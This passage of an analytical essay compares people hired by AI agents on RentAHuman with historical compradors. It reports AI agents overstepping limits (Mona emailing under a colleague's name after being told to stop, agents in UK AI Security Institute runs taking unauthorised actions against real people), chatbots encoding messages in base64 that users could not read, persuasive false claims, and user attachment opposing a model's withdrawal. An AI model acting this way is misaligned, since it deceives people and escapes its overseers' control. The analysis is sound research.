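Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, made the first measurement of the site in a preprint. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 listings that the public API returned, which had been posted over about two weeks. Each account's identifier depends on how the account connects to the site, so the researchers could separate listings posted through a web browser from those posted through the API or MCP, which they call programmatic channels. Programmatic channels accounted for 99 listings, or 32.7 per cent, from 28 accounts.

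Several details suggest that software wrote many of these 99 listings with little human attention. The median gap between programmatic listings was four minutes, against 34 minutes for listings from the web. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings told workers to send their results to a "localhost" address, which refers to whatever computer it is used on. Workers could not have delivered anything to the client that way, so probably nobody had read the instructions before they were posted.

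The paper calls 32.7 per cent a lower bound, because software that operates a web browser would look like a human visitor. That is right for the share of listings that software posted, but the figure is weak evidence of how many jobs an AI system thought of, because a person can use an API key or tell an agent exactly what to post. The programmatic share fell after the launch, to 24.3 per cent of the listings from 10 February on. Some of the early traffic may have come from people trying out a site that was in the news.

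Workers could not tell which listings came through the programmatic channels. The client type was given as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from those channels. Display names were also unreliable, since one account posted under three names, including "Claude".

The same field showed a different pattern three months later. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected listings through searches on 31 May and removed advertisements and other posts that offered no task. Of the 779 that remained, all but one from RentAHuman, 676 had the label "human", 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 had "other". The 72 came from only 20 display names. Users or the platform assign the labels, and YeckehZaare could not verify them.

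The data do not firmly support the claim by Parolari and newspapers that people created 87 per cent of the listings. If the label had been as unreliable in May as in February, some of the 676 would have come from software too.

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. This is the better evidence that AI systems do little of the hiring, because Liteplo markets the site as a place where AI agents hire people and so has a commercial reason to say the opposite. The home page also now offers sign campaigns, design comparisons and user testing, which are ordinary services for human businesses.

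The legal position is the same whoever thought of the task. An AI agent is not a legal person, so an unpaid worker has to claim his pay from whoever runs the agent, though he may know only a display name. The operator is usually a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

### How much work people get

RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page. The number of people who have earned anything is certainly far smaller, but no public source gives it. In February the site could pay workers only after they connected a cryptocurrency wallet, and according to Teletica, citing Gizmodo, only a fraction had done so.

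Clients had filled about 2.4 per cent of the worker places on offer, judging by the figures in Mehta and Deshkumar's preprint. Mehta and Deshkumar write that clients had wholly or partly filled 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4 per cent, but this cannot be right, because they also count 168 listings as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 must be worker places. A listing can offer many places, as when a client wants 500 people to follow a social media account, and the 303 listings together offered 12,049. The preprint also attributes 194 of the 295 to nine partly filled listings, which makes sense only if the 295 are places.

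Even that number is uncertain, because the preprint elsewhere gives the rate as 0.8 per cent. It also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table, and the table's three channels add up to the lower one. On either count, there were at least 100 applications for every place a client filled, which leaves an individual worker with little power to bargain.

Mass listings make the fill rate look worse than it is for ordinary errands. Counted by listing, 39 had an assigned worker and nine had some of their places filled, together about one in six. Another 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of these showed no worker hired.

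Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients were taking applicants' work and then closing the listing without paying. One of them tested this by applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. The escrow did not help him because it protects workers only after they are hired. His single application shows that the trick is possible, but not that it explains the other 35 cases. Some clients may have been testing the site, and others may have paid workers elsewhere.

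Excluding two joke listings that offered about a million dollars each, the median price was 25 dollars per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than ten dollars.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days looking for work on the site in February and earned nothing. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he asked for only five dollars an hour, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. One client offered ten dollars for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but never replied to his application. An agent called Adi offered 110 dollars for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages within 24 hours, and also an email. He earned nothing from a third job either.

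Two of the jobs Rogers tried were publicity for the AI industry, and only some of the site's listings require physical work. Mehta and Deshkumar count 14 that required in-person work. They give this as 8.3 per cent, which fits the 168 open listings but not all 303. YeckehZaare found that 378 of his 779 listings, or 48.5 per cent, involved some action in the physical world. Part of the difference comes from the methods used. Mehta and Deshkumar appear to have relied on the site's own setting for remote work, while YeckehZaare had two people read every listing and a third settle their disagreements. His figure is the better measure of how much physical work clients wanted.

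YeckehZaare's coders found that clients also asked for evidence, including a photograph in 37.1 per cent of listings and proof of the worker's identity in 30.9 per cent. For a job that pays 25 dollars, a worker may thus have to give his name and face to a client whose identity he cannot check.

Of the listings labelled agent or bot, 75.0 per cent were for physical work, compared with 44.7 per cent of those labelled human. This would make sense if agents come to the site for things they cannot do themselves, while human clients mostly want marketing. But YeckehZaare rightly treats the difference as a hypothesis. He chose the comparison after seeing the data, and 30 of the 72 listings were for research fieldwork, so a few clients with similar projects could have produced the whole difference.

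### Listings for dishonest work

Mehta and Deshkumar were mainly looking for abuse. Each read all 303 listings and decided separately whether each one was a security concern. They agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They describe six kinds of abuse, including fraud with online accounts, impersonation and the manipulation of social media.

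It is hard to tell from the paper's figures how many listings were abusive. Its six categories of abuse add up to 35 listings, but its test of screening rules counts 51. The paper also gives 25 dollars as the median price of such work, but that is the median for all listings, and most of the abusive jobs paid less. Its definition of abuse is broad, and includes a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink, which it groups with reconnaissance.

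Human clients were buying dishonest work online long before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in roughly 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a much older site for human clients. Several of the worst listings on RentAHuman came through the web page, so a person probably typed them. The site adds an easy way for software to place such orders, and it is a public website rather than a hidden forum.

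The researchers wrote seven simple rules, such as a search for certain keywords, which together would have caught all 51 abusive listings and only one harmless one. They wrote the rules after labelling these listings, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on new ones. A worse problem is that an agent could divide a crime into jobs that are each legal, as Krook imagines in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. A filter that reads one listing at a time would pass all of them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, therefore calls for filters that can assess combinations of harmless-looking steps. It also warns against generalising from the early RentAHuman figures until someone has repeated the measurement on other sites and at other times.

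### The porter and the comprador

The man who held the sign in Budapest did physical work for a principal who could not be there, as did a comprador's buyer who went upcountry with a chest of silver, but the buyer had to use much more judgement. The man in Budapest had almost nothing to decide, because the client had chosen the square, the words, the hours and the fee. The buyer had to choose the suppliers, judge the tea, settle the price and get the goods back to Shanghai, and his employer learned the result weeks later.

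The sign-holder's counterpart in the treaty ports was the porter. A comprador at Butterfield & Swire was responsible, among other duties, for loading and unloading cargo, and he needed gangs of labourers to do it. He often dealt with them through labour contractors and foremen. The foreign partner dealt only with the comprador. He did not know the porters' names and could not have given them an order they understood.

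On RentAHuman the client writes directly to the worker. A trading house needed a layer of managers partly because its partners could not speak to the workers, but an AI agent can. It can also write separate instructions for twenty workers and look at twenty photographs afterwards, at very little cost. The account that posted a listing every half-minute did not need a foreman to pass on its orders.

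This works as long as the client can describe the job fully beforehand and tell from the proof whether the worker has done it. A photograph can show that a shop is open, but not whether its owner is about to go bankrupt, which is the kind of thing trading houses paid compradors to know. A comprador's mistake about that became clear only when the debt fell due, so checking a photograph before paying would hardly have caught it. An AI agent that wants such judgement has to hire someone for longer than an afternoon.

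There is little sign yet that agents do so through RentAHuman. YeckehZaare's coders found that 19.4 per cent of listings asked for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. The proportion was 38.9 per cent among listings with an agent or bot label, but a single display name accounted for half of those 72 listings. When YeckehZaare removed it, only three of the remaining 36 asked for anything repeated, a smaller share than among the human clients. Repeating a task, such as taking the same photograph again, also does not make the worker a manager.

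The company does describe some jobs with more responsibility. Its launch text on *RentAHuman*, a page run by its investor, Y Combinator, mentions finding people for a video shoot and organising a local event. Either job involves choosing other people and dealing with problems on the day, as a comprador did. The text does not specify who did these jobs, how much freedom they had or whether a human or an agent hired them.

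The same text mentions a trial of an AI manager at a laundromat. The AI system takes the comprador's place there, as at Andon Café, and the humans do the porters' work, though Mona's baristas are employees and can object to its orders. Adi also did a foreman's job, badly, in sending Rogers ten messages.

RentAHuman does part of a manager's job. It holds the money, and according to Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, which relays reporting by WIRED, its staff settle disputes by hand and it uses paid verification to reduce scams. But the company had a team of three, according to Y Combinator, and hundreds of thousands of profiles. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found its "certified" badge on several of the listings that worried them, and no sign that anyone was removing such listings. The company resembles a labour exchange more than a comprador's office, because it doesn't choose or supervise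 the workers as a comprador did.

No one in this market holds the comprador's position. The agent or its operator gives the orders and judges the results, and the site holds the fee. A worker who has done one errand knows only about that errand, and the client can replace him with the next applicant. The comprador had power over his employer because he controlled the staff, the silver, the customers and the market news, and a market for single errands gives no worker control of all of these.

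### What robots could take over

AI systems might not depend on people for physical work for long, and robots already do some of it. Starship Technologies, whose small wheeled robots carry food and groceries along pavements, said in October 2025 that they had made more than nine million deliveries. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent months loading metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina.

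All three work in places that somebody has prepared or mapped for them. An errand on RentAHuman can be anywhere and usually happens once. General-purpose household robots are closer to what such errands need, but they were at an early stage. The robot maker 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a human-shaped robot priced at 20,000 dollars, and planned to have its staff steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned, so a person would still be doing part of the work.

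Location is a bigger obstacle to using robots than price. A 20,000-dollar robot that did one 25-dollar errand after another would earn back its price in 800 jobs. But an agent that needs one photograph from Porto and another from Budapest would need a robot in each city, while both cities already have people who could take the photographs.

Some of the site's work could disappear without any robot. In February, one automated client posted seven listings that asked people to telephone an organisation, in at least one case to confirm its opening hours, and voice software can make such calls. A fixed camera or a satellite image will sometimes replace a visit. But a robot could not take jobs in which the client is paying specifically for a human, such as following a page with friends, giving a signature or proving one's identity. Nearly a third of YeckehZaare's listings asked for proof of identity.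 Better robots would shift the demand for human helpers towards people who lend their names and reputations.

People on RentAHuman may be speeding this up. The tasks in the company's launch text include recording household chores, which robot makers use as training data. A worker paid to film himself folding laundry helps to train a machine that could later do the folding.

An AI system that used robots would still need human intermediaries, because somebody has to own the robots. A firm that kept robots in a hundred cities and rented them to AI agents by the hour would need premises, insurance, permits and staff to rescue stuck robots. Its staff would know the local streets and officials, and the firm could refuse a job or raise its price. For an agent that depended on it, the firm would be much more like a comprador than anybody the agent can now hire for 25 dollars.

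## Vouching for an AI system and winning trust for it

A comprador's guarantee gave a foreign bank enough confidence to lend to small Chinese banks it knew little about. Errands like those on RentAHuman do not provide that confidence.

### How the comprador's guarantee worked

The practice grew out of the trade at Canton, where the guild merchants of the Cohong were liable for one another's foreign debts from 1780 to 1842. *The Chinese cornerstone of modern banking* argues that this arrangement inspired the first law on bank deposit insurance, New York's Safety Fund law of 1829. Once the guild had lost its monopoly, compradors took over as guarantors for Chinese merchants. According to *Cantonese Compradors*, Western firms preferred a comprador who spoke good English, but they cared more about his business connections, through which he learned who was likely to pay.

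An example with invented numbers shows why this was valuable. A foreign bank is considering lending 10,000 taels to a small Chinese bank, which would repay 10,500. The foreign bank cannot judge the borrower, so it assumes a one in ten chance that the borrower will fail and repay nothing. On average it would get back 9,450 taels, less than it lent, so it refuses.

The comprador has dealt with the borrower for years and puts the chance of failure at one in a hundred. He promises to pay the full 10,500 taels if the borrower fails, and charges the bank 200 taels for the promise. The promise costs him 105 taels on average, leaving him 95. As long as the comprador can pay, the bank ends up with 10,300 taels whatever happens to the borrower, so it makes the loan.

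The bank could also infer from the comprador's fee that he thought failure was unlikely. If he had put the chance at one in ten, the promise would have cost him 1,050 taels on average, and he would have been foolish to make it for 200. But a man with no money could make the same promise about any borrower and keep the fee, since nobody could collect from him. The bank could rely on the comprador's judgement only because he had something to lose if he was wrong, so it wanted his deposit and his own guarantors first.

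Guarantees of this kind were still regular business in the Japanese port of Kobe in the 1930s. Nishimura (2020), in *Relations Between the Yokohama Specie Bank and Chinese Merchants in 1930s Kobe*, describes how Chinese exporters there took payment in bills of exchange, which a buyer abroad would honour later, but wanted cash at once. The comprador of the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank bought the bills from merchants he dealt with, guaranteed them and passed them to the bank. Both the bank and the merchant paid him a fee.

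The system's weakness was that the comprador might not have enough money to cover his guarantees. If the comprador in the example guaranteed ten such loans and all the borrowers failed together, as many native banks in Shanghai did in 1883, he would owe 105,000 taels. A deposit of 10,000 taels would cover less than a tenth of that.

A comprador's debts could fall on the people who had vouched for him. The Hongkong Weekly Press of 7 May 1896 printed a judgment about Wong Tsik Hing, comprador to the shipping firm Douglas Lapraik. Wong was heavily in debt by the end of 1889. A man named Tso lent him 10,000 dollars and agreed to become his new surety, under an agreement that promised Tso half the income of the comprador's office and provided for daily checks of the accounts. Tso then backed out. Wong's existing sureties had to make good 40,000 dollars and lost the property they had pledged, and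 Wong went bankrupt within the year.

### Who would pay if an AI agent defaulted

The comprador's guarantee mainly protected the foreign principal against local people. An AI agent needs a guarantee that protects the people it deals with, because its landlord, suppliers and staff want to know that it will pay them and behave properly.

Old Canton had this kind of surety too. Every foreign ship needed a Cohong merchant who answered to the Chinese authorities for its customs duties and its crew's conduct. In March 1839 Lin Zexu, the commissioner the emperor had sent to stop the opium trade, punished two of the leading merchants for the conduct of foreigners they could not control. He had them taken in chains to the foreigners' quarter to make the foreigners give up their opium.

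Mona's suppliers in Stockholm relied on Andon Labs, which owes the café's debts itself. The company is therefore not a guarantor in the strict sense of a third party who pays when the debtor does not. In purchases by AI agents, that third party is probably most often a bank. When an agent pays with a card, the bank that issued the card promises to pay the shop and then has to collect from the cardholder.

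Insurers come closer to vouching for an agent's behaviour. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by chatbots' mistakes. Like Tso, an insurer wants to inspect the business before taking on the risk. In late 2025, however, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Some in the industry feared that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, leaving an insurer in the position of the comprador whose ten borrowers all failed together.

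These are all companies. Among individuals, the closest match to the comprador is a founder who personally guarantees a lease, as landlords often ask of small firms. A founder who did this for a shop run by an AI agent would risk his own savings, so he would have a strong reason to check what the agent was ordering.

An AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet might also put up a deposit without any guarantor. It could lock money into a program that paid the supplier automatically when a bill went unpaid. This could work for debts that software can verify, but hardly for a dispute about whether the food made a customer ill. The agent's reputation would be a poor substitute for a deposit, because an agent with a bad record can start again under another name. A comprador who cheated would have found this harder, because people knew his family and home district.

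### Lending a face or an account

A person can help an AI system look trustworthy without promising anything, for example by appearing in its videos, reading its words aloud over the phone or letting it use their account on a professional network. Other people may then assume that somebody has checked the system and will answer for it, even if the person has not checked it or agreed to take responsibility.

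In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that actors who had licensed their likenesses to Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video presenters, had found their faces in propaganda for the governments of Burkina Faso and Venezuela. The actors' embarrassment was a kind of loss, but they had not chosen the words, and viewers who believed the videos could claim nothing from the actors.

A person who lends an identity may risk a great deal without protecting anyone else. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept company laptops in her home so that North Korean IT workers could pass as Americans working remotely. The scheme deceived more than 300 American companies, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The companies could not have relied on her risk, because they did not know she existed. The comprador's stake created trust because the firm knew about it and held part of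 it in its own safe.

An AI system may not need a real person to vouch for it. An invented person costs less than a hired one and has nothing to lose. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that used false identities.

### Persuading people directly

AI agents often speak to people directly. One named Luna has held job interviews, and another, Adi, pressed its flower delivery on a reporter in repeated messages. An agent that could win people over by itself would have less need for a human to speak for it.

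The best evidence comes from text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

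The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers. Most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion relative to the neutral chat and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI systems' lead, in points |
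|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

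Accuracy mattered much less. The total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner gave them false information. A comprador lost money if he wrongly vouched for a borrower, but these AI systems lost nothing by making false claims, which could still persuade people.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a bonus of one pound and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

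Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers no longer detected an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

The results are weaker evidence about trust than about persuasion. Participants gave an opinion or gave away a small sum they had just received, and none had to lend to their partner or depend on its promises. A landlord who has read an excellent letter from an AI agent still needs to know who will pay the rent. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, whereas compradors relied on their acquaintance with the people they dealt with. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI systems' advantage may not extend to persuaders whom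 people already know and trust.

It is less clear whether an AI system gains much from knowing the person it addresses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, messages tailored to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but another found only small effects from personalisation. Even if personalisation adds little to persuasion, a lender would still want to know the borrower before deciding on a loan.

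### People who act for AI systems unpaid

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, described people who had become unpaid spokesmen for a chatbot. They were mostly Reddit users who believed they had awakened a conscious being, usually in OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Lopez, the behaviour spread quickly from April 2025, shortly after an update to the model.

In a typical case, the user introduced the chatbot's persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. Within a few weeks the chatbot was also writing nearly all of his comments. Many users published prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or campaigned for AI rights. Some copied messages back and forth between two chatbots. In one such exchange the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that people cannot read at sight, and Lopez presumes that the users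 no longer knew what they were passing on for the chatbots. Compradors were in the opposite position, since the trading houses they worked for could not read their books.

Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts by hand and told a reader that she had recorded 115 cases. She guessed that there were at least 2,000, and perhaps tens of thousands. Her cases are good evidence that the behaviour exists, but not of how common it is, because she searched the forums where such users gather. She also found few transcripts of the private conversations, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot led users and how much it followed them.

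Readers of the post objected to the word "parasitic". One suggested that the users might just be giving misguided help to beings they believed were in trouble. Lopez answered that many were also acting out of self-importance that the chatbot had encouraged. Another reader questioned her statement that most cases were clearly parasitic, and the post now presents the claim as her impression. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, complained that discussion of the comparison had been mostly descriptive and asked what the comparison would predict.

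GPT-4o also had many admirers who made no mystical claims about it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company brought the model back as an option. Lopez credits GPT-4o with inspiring the campaign, but customers can protest the loss of a product without being prompted by it.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Paying customers also complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people may exaggerate their grief for an audience.

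The campaign lasted much longer than those nine days. Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent mentioned the model's style and answers, and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, sorted the posts into categories. Posting peaked around 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice, and this time the company did not give way to the protest.

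*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that users' attachment to a model is itself a safety concern, because a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The danger would be greatest if a company needed to withdraw an unsafe model.

Consular protection saved a Moroccan broker money on taxes. GPT-4o's defenders got no protection from the model and were trying to protect it from the company that owned it. This resembles a consul's protégés petitioning Paris not to recall him, except that the protégés would have been thinking of their own taxes. Chinese converts who held land in their own names for a mission are a closer match for the people Lopez described, because they acted partly out of belief. Their motives were mixed, though, since missionaries sometimes supported converts in lawsuits.

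The difference in motive affects how such a relationship can end. A sultan could hope to win back a protégé by taxing him less, but a better offer means little to someone who thinks he is defending a friend. His devotion depends on his conversation with the chatbot continuing, though, and the company that runs the chatbot can stop it. Lopez reports that posting for the chatbots fell off after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and that many users went back to their earlier interests. Some had already stopped after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie.

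AI agents may now need human intermediaries less. Since January 2026 they have been able to post for themselves on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Duties to disclose an AI system

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people about some uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain its scope. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

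A company that provides an AI system meant to deal directly with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, and that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Organisations that use AI systems must label deepfakes and some published text, and must tell people when they use a system to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

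Mona sent emails in its colleagues' names before Article 50 applied. An agent that did the same now would probably put its provider in breach, because the official reading the emails would believe she was dealing with an employee rather than an AI system. Similarly, a worker in Porto who exchanges messages with an AI agent should learn that it is one, even though RentAHuman has labelled listings by software "human".

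The law is much harder to apply when a person speaks for the AI system. If a man meets the landlord and repeats what an AI system has told him to say, the landlord is dealing directly with a person, so the duty to inform does not seem to apply. The rule on deepfakes does not cover his real face. The rule on text applies to material that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act also exempts people who use AI systems for personal, non-professional purposes, probably including most of the Reddit users Lopez studied.

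Article 50 may therefore make human fronts more attractive to anyone who wants to hide an AI system, since the system can no longer lawfully pose as a human. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a system loses by disclosing that it is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An official or a landlord may react differently from a reader of political messages, because they must decide whether to do business with the sender.

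The exception for editorial responsibility closely resembles the comprador's guarantee. An editor who accepts responsibility for an AI system's text can be sued over it, so readers have some reason to think the editor has checked it.

Under the *Restatement*, a man who conceals that he is signing a lease for someone else is normally a party to the contract himself, so the landlord could still claim the rent from him. The same is true if he signs openly for an AI system with no operator. In effect, he guarantees the rent, though his promise is worth no more than the money he has.

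## Whom the human intermediary serves, and who protects them

A comprador got both his orders and his protection from one trading house, while a protégé could work for one party and get his protection from another. For example, a Moroccan broker who bought wool for a French merchant worked for the merchant, but France protected him. Someone who takes instructions from an AI agent may find it hard to say whom they work for or who protects them.

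### Three possible principals

The operator is the obvious principal, because it set the agent to work. Another candidate is the platform, a company whose service the job passes through, such as the site that lists an errand or the developer that supplies the agent's model. The last candidate is the AI system itself. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whose goal the task serves, whose money pays for it, and who can call it off.

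| | Points to the operator | Points to the platform | Points to the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does the task serve? | The operator's business, research or whim | The platform's own business, beyond its usual fee | An aim that no person gave the agent |
| Whose money pays? | The operator's, or an account it filled | The platform's own, not a client's money in escrow | Money that no person owns or can reach |
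| Who can call it off? | The operator, by changing the agent's orders or switching it off | Only the platform | Only the agent |

Money is easy to pass along, so the name on a payment is weak evidence of whom a worker serves. Whose goal the work advances matters most in principle, but a worker hired for a single errand can seldom tell. In practice, the best guide is who can call the job off, because a worker, a victim or a court can turn to whoever has that power.

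A barista at Andon Café who unpacks a delivery because Mona told him to on Slack is clearly serving the operator, Andon Labs, which set Mona's aim, put up the money and can close the café whenever it likes. Nobody at Andon Labs wanted the 120 eggs, but the barista who carried them in was still working for the café, just as a porter still worked for the trading house when a partner had bought the wrong tea.

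Platforms can usually do no more than stop a job. RentAHuman can close an account, but the client pays the fee and receives the work, such as a photograph. A model's developer is further removed from the work, since it could cut off thousands of agents without knowing what any of them had ordered. A platform would become the principal if it ordered work for itself, for example if a robot maker ran an errand site and hired its users to film their chores.

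Truth Terminal is a much harder case. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, launched this chatbot on X in 2024. He built it by further training Llama 70b, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lazar (2024), a philosopher, reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that the bot could post what it liked, but that Ayrey removed racist posts and chose which messages it would answer. Lazar calls Ayrey "the agent's agent" because he consulted the bot and then acted for it.

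Ayrey's descriptions of his role support more than one answer about whom he served. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said the model's humour had persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf". He also said that he picked among the branches of text it produced and steered it towards novel ones, so he helped shape the instructions he followed. The bot's main aim, spreading a joke religion, was partly his too, since he had written a paper about that religion with Claude.

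The bot also complained to Ayrey that he turned it off when he had finished playing with it. Complaining was all it could do, so Ayrey had the power to stop. He was both operator and intermediary, and he mostly served himself.

### The objection that an AI system is a tool

Some critics would remove the last column from the table. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that the debate about AI systems as intelligent agents rests on a mistake. In their account, agents such as people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, correct their picture of it and set themselves new goals. They describe a large model as a statistical summary of what people have written, drawn and said.

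The article therefore groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of producers and buyers into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model condenses text in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The article suggests that people take the chatbot for a character because they have always found big impersonal systems easier to think about that way.

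If this is right, a man in Porto can't work for an AI system any more than he can work for a library catalogue. He works for the person who typed the request or the company that set up the software. The comparison with compradors would then do some harm, because calling the agent his master hides that person or company. Farrell and colleagues care a lot about who owns the models, because concentrated ownership may let the owners take most of the gains. In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, two of the four call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

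The 2025 article says there is no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the capacities of an agent, but that all existing systems were very far from having them. It was also about models that produce text and images. An AI agent in 2026 contains a model but also has tools and a task, and it can keep acting for hours after the person who set the task has gone to bed.

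Agents have used that freedom in ways their operators forbade. Mona kept writing to the licensing department under a colleague's name after Andon Labs had told it to stop. A more serious case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government and whose account Schneier quotes in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, a page of his security blog. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

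These runs are good evidence that an agent's actions can depart from its operator's wishes, but poor evidence that the agents had interests of their own. They seem to have been trying to solve a challenge the institute had set them. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", which fits because a genie grants a wish by means the wisher would have refused. Because the behavior was concentrated in one model, 10 in 122 is also a bad estimate of how often agents in general behave this way.

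For a human intermediary, though, an agent's departure from its principal's wishes matters more than its motive. Suppose one of those agents had hired somebody to plug a device into an office network. The goal and the money would have been the institute's, yet the institute would have been horrified. The comprador at David Sassoon, Sons & Company who bought gold under the firm's seal raised the same difficulty, and nobody needed to know his motives to settle who owed the sellers.

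The objection also contains an answer to itself. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to bureaucracies, and people work for bureaucracies. A clerk serves a ministry that has no mind, and a comprador served a trading house that outlived its founders. A principal needs some standing that lets it make and keep promises, but it doesn't need an inner life. The law gave the ministry and the trading house that standing. It gives AI systems none, which is a better reason than their lack of consciousness to doubt that anyone works for one today.

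### Who owns an AI system's money

An AI system with its own money would be the strongest candidate for a principal, and the bot Truth Terminal became famous for seeming to have some. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, joked with it on X in the summer of 2024 and sent it 50,000 dollars in bitcoin. That autumn an unknown person created a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT, named after the bot's joke religion. The bot posted a wallet address at another user's invitation, and by 20 October it had about 1.93 million GOAT tokens, worth just over a million dollars on paper at 52 cents each.

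The token's price depended partly on buyers' belief that a machine was writing the posts. According to Lazar, it plummeted when somebody took a spelling mistake as proof of a human author, then recovered. Ayrey held 1.25 million tokens, worth more than 800,000 dollars when Lazar wrote. An intermediary in that position gains if he appears to do less than he does. Ayrey described his editing openly, but Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* reports that he credited the bot with making a website and helping to register a domain name when it had done neither.

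The bot could not own any of this money. In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia* (2020) the High Court of New Zealand held that cryptocurrency is property, which one person can hold on trust for another. Somebody therefore owned the tokens, most likely Ayrey, because he controlled the wallet. Even Andreessen's gift may have been meant for him, since Helm, in *The Information*, took it as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project.

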